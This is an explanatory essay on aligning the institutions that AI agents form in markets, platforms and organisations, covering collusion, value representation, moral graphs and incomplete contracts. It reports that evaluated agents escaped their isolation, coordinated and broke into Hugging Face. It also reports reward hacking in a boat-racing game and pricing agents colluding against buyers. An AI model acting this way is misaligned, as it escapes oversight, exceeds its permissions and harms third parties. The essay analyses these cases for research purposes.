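# Aligning the institutions that AI agents form in markets and organisations

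## Institutions, mediating agents and what alignment means for them

Institutional alignment is the degree to which an institution's outcomes and procedures accord with the values of the people it affects. Economists and political scientists define an institution as a set of rules, norms and means of enforcement that structures how parties deal with one another. In an auction, these are the bidding rules, the bidders' habits and the consequences for a winner who does not pay. AI systems have begun to take part in institutions that used to include only people. They set prices, bargain, do the work of employees and run marketplaces where others trade.

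Most work on AI alignment concerns whether a single system does what its designer or user intended. This leaves out the possibility that several AI systems each do exactly what their owners want but, by dealing with one another repeatedly, settle into a pattern that harms people who own none of them.

### Rules, norms and enforcement

In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, the economic historian Douglass North (1993) divided institutions into formal rules such as laws, informal norms such as conventions and codes of conduct, and the enforcement of both. He compared institutions to the rules of a game and organisations, such as firms, trade unions and city councils, to its players. The rules determine which organisations form. In his example, a framework that rewards piracy leads to pirate organisations. North also argued that people with the bargaining power to create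 formal rules usually do so in their own interest, and seldom to make society more efficient. His argument gives little reason to expect that institutions among AI agents will turn out well if left alone.

An institution can also form without a designer. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, which intended to keep them isolated from one another. Törnberg (2026) recounts in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that the agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them then joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the evaluation worked. In North's terms, these agents had their own informal norms, which conflicted with the formal rules.

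The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, sorted rules into three levels. Operational rules govern everyday dealings. Collective-choice rules settle who may change the operational rules, and how. Constitutional rules settle who holds that authority. In an online marketplace, a limit of one price change an hour would be an operational rule. A rule letting the platform change that limit after thirty days' notice would be a collective-choice rule. The company's charter and the law, which together determine who may run the platform and who can overrule it, would be constitutional rules. *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework* calls the middle level "policy" and lists markets, courtrooms, corporate boardrooms and the family dinner table among the settings that Ostrom's scheme fits.

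The levels help to locate a fault. If an agent correctly follows a bad operational rule, retraining the agent won't fix the problem, and someone with collective-choice authority has to change the rule. Törnberg uses the same distinction to argue that people should keep authority over an agent population's purposes and the risks it may take, and leave the agents free to work out the everyday steps. He adds that those who hold this authority must be accountable to the people affected.

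### Three positions for a mediating agent

A mediating agent is an AI system that acts between parties and may represent one of them, as a seller's pricing software does. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) note that algorithms already set prices on digital platforms, and they expect agents to shop and bargain for people as well.

A mediating agent may instead run the venue where the parties meet. In *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues count Uber and Amazon as "online institutions", systems that people and software can enter and leave, where the platform declares and enforces the constraints on every interaction. Every move passes through the platform's interface, so the platform's software can refuse a move outright, which no participant can do to another.

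An agent may also work inside an organisation, as does Codex, the software-engineering agent that OpenAI released in May 2025. These positions can overlap. In the machine-run science Törnberg envisages, agents write papers, review them and decide as editors which findings enter the scientific record. Their operators earn the right to submit papers by supplying adequate reviews.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A pricing agent's principal is the seller, and a coding agent's is the employer. When an agent runs a venue, its principal is normally the platform's owner, but most of its decisions mainly affect the traders.

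No principal can state in advance everything that matters. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. Hadfield and Koh find the same problem in the training of AI systems, where a designer cannot write down a complete reward, so nobody can be sure what the trained agent is optimising. Many failures of AI agents will come from this problem, but the harm in the next example does not, because both agents are perfectly faithful.

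### Why faithful agents are not enough

Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gains 6. If both defect, each gains 3. If only one defects, it gains 9 and the other gains nothing. Each agent gains more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. A social dilemma is a situation like this one, in which each party gains by defecting but all would be better off if all cooperated than if all defected.

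In a hypothetical market, two sellers offer an identical product that costs each of them 2 per unit to make. At a price P, buyers want Q = 140 − 10P units in total. They buy from the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices match. Each seller lets a learning agent set its price. The agent tries different prices, observes the profit and shifts towards the more profitable ones. Over time, the two agents raise the price from 4 to 6.

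Profit is (P − 2) × Q. Consumer surplus is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they paid. Demand falls to zero at a price of 14, so consumer surplus is the area of a triangle, ½ × (14 − P) × Q. Welfare is the total benefit to everyone affected, as measured in a given model. Here it is profit plus consumer surplus.

| | Price 4 | Price 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 | 80 | −20 |
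| Sellers' profit | 200 | 320 | +120 |
| Consumer surplus | 500 | 320 | −180 |
| Total welfare | 700 | 640 | −60 |

Buyers lose 180, of which sellers gain 120. Nobody gains the other 60, which is the value, minus the cost, of twenty units that buyers no longer get.

In a single round, competition would pull the price back down, because an agent that undercuts to 5.90 takes the whole market and earns about 316 instead of its half share of 160. But suppose the game repeats, and each agent charges 6 until the other goes lower, then charges 2, the cost, in every later round. The undercutter gains 156 once and gives up 160 in every round after that. If each agent values each round at least half as much as the one before, neither gains by departing from this strategy, so the price of 6 is part of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. A learning agent might arrive at a similar strategy without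 messaging its rival or being programmed to use it. Economists call it algorithmic collusion when automated sellers keep profits above the competitive level in this way, with or without an agreement. Hadfield and Koh cite findings of it in the laboratory and in real markets.

Neither agent disobeyed or deceived its owner, and an audit of each against its owner's wishes would find nothing wrong. From the sellers' side, the agents have solved a social dilemma by learning to cooperate, at the buyers' expense. So cooperation among agents is not worth promoting for its own sake, because its value depends largely on who is left out of it.

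The fall of 60 is also an incomplete measure, because welfare in this sense adds up money and so counts a loss of 10 the same for a poor buyer as for a rich one. If the sellers were smallholders and the buyers a chain of luxury hotels, many people would prefer the higher price. Thick models of value have been proposed to address this weakness. They record people's reasons and social context as well as their rankings.

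A standard economic objection is that bargaining would undo the harm. North restates Ronald Coase's argument that if striking and enforcing deals cost nothing, the parties would reach the outcome with the highest total income whatever institution they started from. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to make transactions much cheaper. In this case, buyers would lose 180 from the price rise and sellers would gain 120, so if buyers paid sellers 150 to keep the price at 4, each side would have 350 instead of 320. It is doubtful that agents for thousands of scattered buyers could organise such a payment, since each buyer would do best to let the others pay. Even if they managed it, the buyers would be paying the sellers not to raise prices on them, and most people would object to that whatever the totals.

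Rules can address the price rise more directly. A mechanism is a set of rules, payments or sanctions chosen so that self-interested parties produce a desired outcome. Two kinds of enforcement can support it, regimentation and sanctions. Regimentation makes a forbidden action impossible. For example, the marketplace software could reject any price above 4. But someone has to know the right price, and a cap of 4 would make every sale unprofitable if the unit cost rose to 5. A sanction penalises a party after someone detects a breach. The sellers gain 120 a round between them, so if an authority detects the breach half the time, the fine must exceed 240 a round to make the higher price unprofitable. Sanctions leave room for judgement after the event, but someone must be able to define the breach, which is hard here because all either seller did was charge 6.

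### Outcomes, procedures and correction

The imagined payment of 150 restores total welfare to 700, but in a way that buyers have good reason to resent. So it helps to ask separately whether an institution's outcomes are good, whether its procedures are acceptable to the people they affect, and whether people can correct it when it goes wrong. An institution can do well on any one of these and badly on another. A marketplace may deliver low prices but suspend traders without giving a reason. A fair vote among traders may set a fee that drives half of them out of business. A scheme that everyone welcomed at the start may be impossible to change because no one can find out which agent made a decision or who is responsible for it.

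Törnberg similarly separates effectiveness from legitimacy, and treats correction as a separate principle. He wants agents in positions of authority to record their decisions and reasons, and he wants independent appeals that can overturn those decisions. Independence is hard to secure among AI systems. If the agent that decides and the agent that hears the appeal run on the same underlying model, they may make the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that the decision was right. Sanctions and reputations are also less effective against an agent that its operator can copy or replace, so Törnberg would hold an identifiable person or organisation behind the agent accountable. He presents these ideas as hypotheses, and says that nobody can assume that principles drawn from human institutions will work for AI agents.

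It also matters whose values count. Noriega and colleagues say that the design of an online institution always involves at least an owner, a builder and users. The buyers in the pricing example are users, so they would have a say in the design. But Hugging Face, which the agents broke into, had no such say in OpenAI's evaluations.

### Scoring a norm against a value

Computer scientists who study groups of interacting agents have tried to make "aligned" exact. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, describe the world as a set of states and a set of actions that lead from one state to another. A value enters as a preference: for any two states, a number between −1 and 1 records how far a given person or agent, judging by that value alone, prefers the second state to the first. A norm changes where actions lead. Without taxes, the action of receiving a salary leads to a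 state in which one has the whole salary; under a 20% tax it leads to a state with four-fifths of it. To score the norm, one follows the paths that are possible once it is in force and averages the preference over every step:

alignment of norm n with value v = (sum of the preference for the new state over the old, at every step of every path) ÷ (total number of steps)

A positive score means that the norm tends to lead to states preferred under the value. The score is always relative to whoever holds those preferences.

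Sierra and colleagues tested the definition on the dilemma described earlier, with payoffs of 6, 3, 9 and 0, played ten times by agents that choose at random. They compared three norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a rising tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. For someone who prefers more equal totals, the rising tax scored best whenever one player was fixed on a single move. For someone who prefers a larger gain for himself regardless of equality, no tax came first or tied for first. When both players chose at random, the three norms scored alike.

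Under the rising tax, the norm best aligned with equality, two cooperators keep 3 each, and so do two defectors. The tax removes the whole benefit of cooperating, and the model does not return the revenue to anyone. A norm can therefore score high on one value while causing a heavy loss on another that nobody specified.

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, changed the definition so that only the end of each path counts. The alignment of a set of norms with a value is then the average score, from −1 to 1, of the states where the paths end. Their test case is a simulated society of 200 agents who pay tax into a common fund and receive shares of it, with ten agents who always try to evade. They used a program to search for the tax rates, shares, detection rate and fine that would score highest. For equality, measured by the spread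 of wealth, the program found rules that scored 0.95. Under those rules, most of the evaders finished as the richest agents.

Lax enforcement does not explain this. The rules best for equality caught evaders 44% of the time and fined them 61%, and the rules best for fairness had similar figures. Montes and Sierra defined fairness as evaders ending up in the poorest fifth. When they divided the credit for each score among the individual norms, they found that the fine did little for equality, accounting for 0.01 of the gain in equality and 0.42 of the gain in fairness. Rules chosen to serve both values reached only 0.66 on a combined scale.

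Both definitions take the values as given and score norms only by their outcomes. If a dictator and an elected assembly set identical tax rates, the two sets of rules get identical scores. The formulas therefore measure the quality of outcomes but not how rules are made or corrected, unless someone builds that into the description of a state of the system. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* describes another approach, in which a function states directly how far each norm promotes or demotes each value. That function could cover a procedural value such as the right to a hearing, but somebody has to supply the numbers, and no one could detect a wrong number from the outcomes. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that the outcome-based view is by far the most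 common in this line of research. They also regard values as notoriously difficult to specify by hand, so they try to infer from demonstrations what a value means in a given setting and how much weight each agent gives it. They have so far tested this in two simulated settings, a firefighting task and the choice of routes through a road network.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A conceptual argument, such as the two-seller arithmetic, can show that a kind of harm is possible, but not how often it occurs. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. The claim that a price of 6 can last holds for any two sellers in that position, but no longer holds if, say, one of them cannot see what the other charges. Economic models estimate how large the harm is, and the estimate depends on the demand curve the modeller chose.

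In a simulation, researchers put actual learning programs or language models into the market to see whether they reach the high price. Researchers can then change one rule and run the simulation again, which they cannot do in a real market. The results may still depend on the particular model and its instructions, and a simulated buyer cannot consent to anything. Studying consent requires experiments with people, which can show how they instruct their agents and which procedures they will accept. These experiments usually involve small stakes and last a short time.

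Field data record what happened to prices after real sellers adopted pricing software, though early adopters may differ from other sellers in other ways. An incident such as the one at OpenAI proves that something can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. Laws and technical standards set out what someone has a duty to do and who may act on a breach. Compliance depends on enforcement, and assessing that requires field data.

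## Which values an institution should serve and how to represent them

Before anyone can score the norms of a marketplace or social network against a value, someone has to decide whose values count there and write them down in a form that software can use. The form matters because an institution can respond only to what it records. A shop that records only sales figures, for example, cannot distinguish a present someone bought gladly from one they bought to get away from a pushy salesman.

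### How values get lost

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that an AI system can serve its operator perfectly and still do harm, as the two pricing agents did. Part of the reason, on the paper's account, is that software, companies and markets each keep only the part of what people value that they can count. For example, a user of a social network wants meaningful connection. The recommendation software tracks this as engagement, the company's accounts as daily active users, and the stock market as quarterly revenue. In the figures that reach investors, an evening of compulsive scrolling looks at least as good as an evening talking with an old friend.

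The loss is also worse because shared goals are hard to express and correction is slow. Schools, for example, chase standardised test scores because voters and parents have no comparable way to ask for creative or well-rounded citizens. Democratic regulation takes years or decades, while technology changes much faster. "Full-stack alignment" means simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value.

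Edelman and colleagues think the usual ways of recording values cannot stop the loss. Economists mostly use preference orderings, which rank outcomes from best to worst. Someone who puts career above family has the same ranking whether the cause is ambition or pressure from relatives. A ranking also leaves out reasons. If one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, their rankings record only the opposing preferences, which nobody could use to work out a compromise. Preference models also represent customs badly. Applause after a concert is a shared way of showing appreciation, but a preference model has to treat it as something each audience member privately enjoys or profits from.

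AI companies increasingly use written principles. Edelman and colleagues object that a bare instruction such as "be helpful" gives little guidance. When a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, helping could mean supplying them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions. Free text also does not restrict what can be presented as a value. "Family Values" may stand for something a person cares about or may only signal her political side. The researchers exempt the law from this criticism because legal texts come with precedents, procedures for interpretation and duties attached to roles.

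They conclude that institutions need thick models of value that meet three requirements. A thick model must resist distortion by distinguishing a value such as friendship from a craving or a fad, and a change of mind that a person would endorse from one that somebody else engineered. It must represent collective values, such as norms, social roles and trust within a community, without breaking them up into individual wants. And it must generalise, so that an agent in an unforeseen situation can reason from why people hold a value. Such models would constrain the form of a value, much as grammar constrains the form of a sentence, and leave its content to the people who hold it.

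The weak step in the argument is the inference that, because information about people's values is lost, a richer record of those values would solve the problem. A platform's managers may know that users want friendship and still maximise scrolling because advertisers pay for it. In the two-seller market, nobody misunderstood the buyers, who wanted to pay less. A thick model would have described their loss in more detail, but the price would have stayed at 6. North's point that powerful people write rules to benefit themselves also applies here. Edelman and colleagues partly answer this objection by proposing to change what suppliers earn money for. They also concede that thick models are "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

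### Asking people which values are wiser

One option is to set the values from above. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, sort values into universal ethics, the values of nations and industries, and those of single organisations, leaving out individuals' values. They prefer setting values from above to learning them from people's behaviour because they find it more transparent and because learned values may carry the biases of the data.

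*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) elicits values from individuals. Its method, moral graph elicitation, treats a value as a criterion that people use in choosing and that is more than a means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants it to be open that day and intimate enough for a proper talk. Only intimacy counts as a value here, because it reflects what she cherishes, while the restaurant being open is just a means to meeting there.

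The process began with an interview. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. A GPT-4 chatbot asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about a choice in the participant's own life or a person they admired, and what the participant or that person had paid attention to.

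The chatbot turned the answers into a "values card", a title with a short list of things to attend to. A card called "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. About 97% of participants arrived at a card, and the software merged cards that direct attention to the same things.

Participants then compared values. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, such as a believer in discipline who discovers, while talking about astronomy with a friend, that curiosity drives her further. Participants judged whether the person had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarifies what mattered in the old one, or balances it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that context.

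Where a majority agreed, the software drew an arrow from the first card to the wiser one and labelled it with the context. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues found the leading values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. It gives an arrow more weight when it comes from a card that ranks highly. If some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, both judgements raise D's rank.

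Five hundred people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, took part in the process. The median participant took 15 minutes, and the resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. "Informed Autonomy", the value most common among people who said they had had or considered an abortion, rose towards the top of the PageRank order as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. So the method may give weight to relevant experience without anyone naming the experts beforehand, though the evidence is one value on one question.

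Accounts of the headline result, 89%, differ. Klingefjord and colleagues write in their abstract that 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, and in an appendix that 89% endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% found both the process and its output fair. The question participants answered was narrower than these accounts suggest. Each participant saw her own value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that they had judged less wise, and said whether her value had ended up in a fair position. In answer to a separate question, 89.1% said they felt that the process represented them well.

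People saw only three of the graph's 85 values, so the 89% doesn't reflect a judgement of the whole graph. It also doesn't show that they would accept the behaviour of a model trained on the graph, and the survey did not ask whether they thought the right people had taken part. Some of the agreement between participants may come from the stories GPT-4 wrote, because the prompts asked it to make each move look like a gain in wisdom.

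One published interview shows what the format leaves out. A participant began by calling abortion murder, and the chatbot offered her a card about helping users to follow their religious beliefs. She objected that other religions are false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow theirs would violate her own faith. The chatbot replied that the card concerned only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She then accepted the card, but only for fellow Christians. The process recorded the part of her view that others could tolerate and left out the part that put her in conflict with them. That may be a sensible basis for a shared chatbot, but it weakens the comparison with grammar, because the form of the record affected its content.

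Institutions pose a larger difficulty because a market rule often enriches one side at the other's expense, while a chatbot's advice mainly affects the person who asked for it. Klingefjord and colleagues say their process cannot settle questions that are fundamentally about who wins and who loses, and they suggest a vote or separate models for those. The price dispute between buyers and sellers is probably such a question.

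### Paying suppliers for flourishing

Edelman and colleagues propose to address incentives with an AI "market intermediary" that bargains for a large group of consumers. It would pay each supplier according to how much the supplier contributed to customers' flourishing, judged by the customers' own values. A gym, for example, would earn money when its members stayed vigorous, but not for unused memberships. By pooling thousands of customers, the intermediary could match a large company's bargaining power and assess outcomes that no single customer could afford to measure.

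Meaning Labs, in an undated proposal, compares this to health-insurance schemes that pay hospitals for keeping a population healthy. It concedes that health insurance "doesn't work so well", but expects modern AI to make such intermediaries much easier to build. It outlines a prototype with 200 participants in the labour market.

Suppliers would have a strong incentive to game the measure. Suppose the intermediary pays a gym 10 for each point by which a member's vitality score rises. Coaching that makes a member one point fitter costs the gym 8, so it earns 2. Timing the survey for just after a class, when people feel good, also adds a point but costs only 1, so the gym earns 9. If auditors catch this a quarter of the time, the fine has to exceed 28 a point before coaching is more profitable. The gym could also recruit people who were about to get fitter anyway, which is harder to call a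 breach. Checking on members months later, or comparing them with similar people who did not join, would help, but both cost money, and the contract will always be incomplete. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among their open questions.

The intermediary would also hold a good deal of power, though Meaning Labs offers it as an alternative to industry pledges, regulation and redistribution, which it faults for centralising power. The intermediary would assess what customers gain, match them with suppliers and route their money, so it would both represent the buyers and run the market. A supplier with a bad score could lose thousands of customers at once. Competition between intermediaries might keep them honest, but a customer who relies on one to judge whether a gym does her any good would struggle to judge the intermediary itself. She would need published scores, outside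 auditors and the right to take her records elsewhere.

Even if an intermediary uses "customers' own values", someone still has to define flourishing. A contract that covers thousands of people needs a common scale. If one member goes to the gym for company and another to win races, someone has to decide how to weigh a gain in one against a gain in the other. A moral graph could do this by ranking higher the value that more people judged wiser. Edelman and colleagues also suggest higher taxes on economic activity that a thick model identifies as detached from human interests or hostile to them. Customers can leave an intermediary but cannot opt out of a tax, so a government that did this would impose one definition of flourishing on everyone.

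### Corrected preferences, living norms, agreement and votes

Welfare economists have their own way of handling misleading choices. According to Edelman and colleagues, they exclude choices made under distorting conditions such as addiction, or correct for bias and missing information, and count the preferences that remain. Economists can still put these preferences on one scale and weigh buyers' losses against sellers' gains. This is the main practical advantage of preferences over values cards, which nobody can compare in this way.

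Edelman and colleagues reply that preference theory cannot determine which conditions distort a choice or how much information is enough, so economists have to bring in a view of what is good for people from outside the theory. This seems right, but it applies to thick models too, where somebody has to decide which criteria count as values and which changes count as improvements. An economist who excludes choices made under addiction makes one contestable judgement openly, while the moral graph contains many, though its participants made them.

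In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers, Hadfield (2025) rejects extracting values from people's heads and is nearly as sceptical of written constitutions. She argues that groups shape what their members find acceptable, through processes ranging from conversations about a colleague who left the milk out to courts and legislatures. On this view, an AI agent needs normative competence, the ability to recognise a community's norms and act on them in new cases. Memorising norms is not enough, because a model that has learned to avoid pictures showing only white men may apply that rule to German soldiers of 1943, where a human illustrator would know it doesn't apply or ask what the picture was for.

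Hadfield proposes that agents watch what members of a community punish and which authority those members look to when they disagree. In 2025, her laboratory was testing whether language-model agents fit into a group better when prompted to attend to both. She also expects that agents will need digital institutions that show how a community classifies an action.

This could go wrong in the two-seller market, where a third agent that joined and watched for punishment would learn that undercutting is forbidden. Hadfield could answer that the sellers' custom is only one of several institutions, and that courts and legislatures have authority over it. That answer works where the law is clear and people enforce it, but it helps less where the law is unjust or where those who suffer, like the buyers, can't punish anyone. An agent that wanted to break a rule unnoticed could also use its skill at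 predicting punishment to do so, so designers would have to secure its willingness to comply separately.

Contractualist philosophers ask whether people could justify a rule to one another. Some versions of contractualism require the rule to serve everyone's self-interest, while others require that nobody could reasonably reject it. Buyers could reasonably reject a rule that made them pay sellers to keep the price at 4. Edelman and colleagues count contractualism as a source of thick models and suggest that agents could simulate the agreement that affected people would reach. A moderation agent might use such a simulation to work out that a ban on slurs should not apply to members of a minority who have reclaimed a word.

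An agent that simulates people's agreement to a decision does not have their consent. Someone who was never consulted can deny that she would have agreed, and the agent's operator decides whom to simulate and what counts as reasonable. A defender of the method could reply that an institution making thousands of decisions an hour cannot consult everyone about each one, and that a stated justification at least gives people something definite to challenge. That reply is fair if someone independent hears the challenge.

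Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's views into one decision, for example by voting. Voting can fail to produce a clear winner. Suppose three users rank low prices, privacy and fast delivery. The first ranks them in that order, the second puts privacy first, then delivery, then price, and the third puts delivery first, then price, then privacy. Two of the three prefer low prices to privacy, two prefer privacy to fast delivery, and two prefer fast delivery to low prices, so no option beats both of the others. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings of three or more options breaks at least one of a few conditions most people would want it to meet.

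Klingefjord and colleagues object to voting on values for a different reason. People need different values in different circumstances and learn better ones over time, and an average ignores both the context and the learning. They suggest that information about how values fit together might avoid Arrow's problem, but they leave the idea largely unexplored. But their moral graph also combines votes. A majority creates each arrow, PageRank weights the arrows, and the American study produced a small cycle, whose arrows the researchers ignored. A simple vote lets everyone see how much each person's view counted. Votes can also guide the design of rules, as when a learning system proposes a rule and people choose whether to adopt it.

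### A coat at eleven at night

Suppose a woman tells her shopping agent in January that she is saving for a house deposit and wants to spend at most 100 a month on clothes. Late one evening in March, she sees a coat for 180, with a timer showing that the offer ends in an hour, and tells the agent to buy it. The marketplace has to decide what its shopping agents should do in such cases. If only her latest choice counts, the agent buys the coat.

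A welfare economist who judges welfare by corrected preferences would ask whether something distorted the choice. If the timer is fake, the marketplace should ban it and let her return the coat. If the timer is genuine and she understands the price, the purchase counts as good for her, and she has changed her mind about the budget. Some economists would also give weight to her preference about which of her preferences should take priority, but they would then need a reason to favour what she wanted in January over what she wanted in March.

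On the thick view, the agent should find out what the savings and the coat mean to her. If she wants the house to be independent and needs the coat for a job interview, the two goals fit together and the agent buys the coat. If she has had a bad day, the agent might say so and suggest that she wait until tomorrow to decide. An intermediary could hold back part of the seller's payment until she had worn the coat for a few months and was still glad she bought it. The danger is that an agent skilled at such conversations could talk her into or out of almost anything. Edelman and colleagues list the line between moral assistance and subtle manipulation as an open question.

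Hadfield's approach would start from what people expect of someone who shops for another person. A human assistant who knew about the deposit would probably mention it once and then buy the coat. An assistant who refused to buy it might lose the job, and one who didn't mention the deposit might be criticised later. Shopping agents are new, so there may be no settled custom about how far they should go, and the marketplace would need a recognised body, such as a consumer authority, to rule on it.

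A contractualist would look for a rule that nobody affected could reasonably reject. One candidate lets a user choose, in January, a 24-hour wait on any purchase over her budget, which she can lift only with a day's notice. If she objects to the wait in March, she cannot complain that someone else imposed it, and sellers have a weak claim to sales that buyers would abandon after a day's wait. A compulsory wait for all users would be harder to justify to people who never asked for one.

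The marketplace could also let its users vote on the default. Suppose 40 of 100 users want agents to buy at once, 35 want a reminder first and 25 want a day's delay. If each user votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins, agents buy at once. But if users rank the options and everyone who doesn't put the reminder first puts it second, then in head-to-head comparisons the reminder beats buying at once by 60 to 40 and the delay by 75 to 25. The default depends on how the marketplace counts the votes, and its owner, who earns a commission on the coat, would probably prefer the method that lets the agent buy at once.

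## What can be proved about rules, contracts and agents' motives

Once the users of a marketplace have agreed on what it should achieve, they still need to get agents with different owners to bring it about. They could write rules under which even a selfish agent does best by behaving well, or require agents that give weight to other people's interests. Economists and computer scientists have proved results about both approaches, and most of these results depend on how much the rule-maker can observe.

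### Rules for selfish agents

Game theorists usually start from the rules of a game and work out how self-interested players will behave. In mechanism design, the designer starts from the desired outcome and works back to the rules, without knowing the players' private information (*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, 2026).

Suppose a platform sells one advertising slot to three agents, whose owners value it at 10, 7 and 4. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If all three bid these values, the first agent pays 7 and gains 3. Bidding 8 would change nothing, and bidding 6 would lose the slot. The second agent could win by bidding 11, but it would pay 10 for something worth 7 to its owner. No agent can do better than to bid its owner's true value, whatever the others bid.

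The revelation principle makes the designer's search for a mechanism easier. As *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) summarises it, any incentive mechanism has an equivalent in which the parties only have to report their private information and do best by reporting it truthfully.

The auction requires the platform to observe every bid, verify that the winner got the slot, enforce payment and prevent side deals. For example, if the second agent agrees to bid nothing, the winner pays 4 instead of 7, and the two agents can share the 3 that the winner saves.

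Some goals conflict even when rules are perfectly enforced. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no trading rules can guarantee all at once that every worthwhile deal goes through, that nobody subsidises the trade and that neither party loses by taking part. A marketplace operator who wants bargaining agents to close every worthwhile deal may therefore have to subsidise some deals.

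### Contracts that selfish agents would sign

Here is a social dilemma with small numbers. The table gives an agent's own payoff.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

An agent always gets 1 more by defecting, so two selfish agents end up with 1 each. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets agents sign a binding contract before they play. In its example, which has the same structure, a defector must pay 1.5 to a partner who cooperates. If the partner cooperates, the agent now gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If the partner defects, it gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases, and two selfish agents would sign because each ends up with 2 instead of 1.

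Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general result for multi-step games in which every agent observes everything. If the agents can agree to a wide enough range of binding payments, every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats gives them the highest total payoff available. The payments may have to be very large, and the contract must identify who departed from the plan.

The theorem does not specify how the agents divide the gain, and in the proof the agent that proposes the contract keeps all of it. In the dilemma above, the proposer could charge its partner 1 for signing. The proposer would then end up with 3 and the partner with 1, no more than the partner would have had without a contract. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, notes the same risk of unequal shares.

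The "highest total" also includes only the agents in the game. The two sellers from the pricing example could sign such a contract and commit to a price of 8, which maximises their joint profit. Consumer surplus would then be 180, compared with 500 at a price of 4.

### Why contracts have gaps

A complete contract would specify an agent's reward for every action in every circumstance and be enforceable. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists reasons why people rarely write one. People cannot think of everything, drafting takes time, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. The parties may also plan to renegotiate or to let a judge fill the gaps, and one of them may keep quiet about a gap to protect an advantage. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete but has no provision for a hurricane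 that destroys the crop.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that gaps in AI systems' reward functions have most of the same causes as gaps in contracts. OpenAI once rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, and the agent circled the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward.

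One lesson from economics is that a strong incentive to improve a measurable result may damage other results that nobody can measure. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend repairs that customers don't need. The garage may do better with a weaker incentive, even though it can count repairs accurately.

Their main argument is that norms from outside a contract fill its gaps. If a worker is hired to carry boxes across a room and a vase later appears in her path, she walks round it even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she expects to pay for breakages, damage her reputation or feel guilty. Lawyers call such unwritten duties implied terms, and courts and customs supply them. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems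 that can consult outside norms, an ability much like the normative competence that Hadfield calls for. A fixed rule about vases wouldn't be enough, because the vase hardly matters if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

This argument relies on an imperfect analogy, because the worker has wants of her own that a fine can affect, while a robot pursues whatever its designers rewarded. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a robot trained on the wrong reward is already in conflict with its designers, so the designers need to think about it strategically. When agents with different owners deal with one another, both the instructions each agent receives and the agreement between the agents have gaps.

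### A gap that no rule can close

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) sets out to prove that gaps in contracts limit what rules can achieve. It assumes a finite list of possible states of the world, which the language of a contract partitions into cells. The contract can refer to a cell but cannot distinguish the states inside it. A cell is "incontractible" if no single combination of actions is best in all of its states.

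Suppose two companies each have an agent that decides every day whether to send its company's sales data to the other company. Each company starts the day with 1, and sending costs the sender 1. On 80% of days the data are sound and worth 2 to the company that receives them. On the other 20% a fault has corrupted them, and they cost the recipient 2. Both agents know which kind of day it is, but the contract cannot refer to it.

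| | Sound data | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| Both send | 2 each, total 4 | −2 each, total −4 |
| Only one sends | 0 for the sender, 3 for the other, total 3 | 0 for the sender, −1 for the other, total −1 |
| Neither sends | 1 each, total 2 | 1 each, total 2 |

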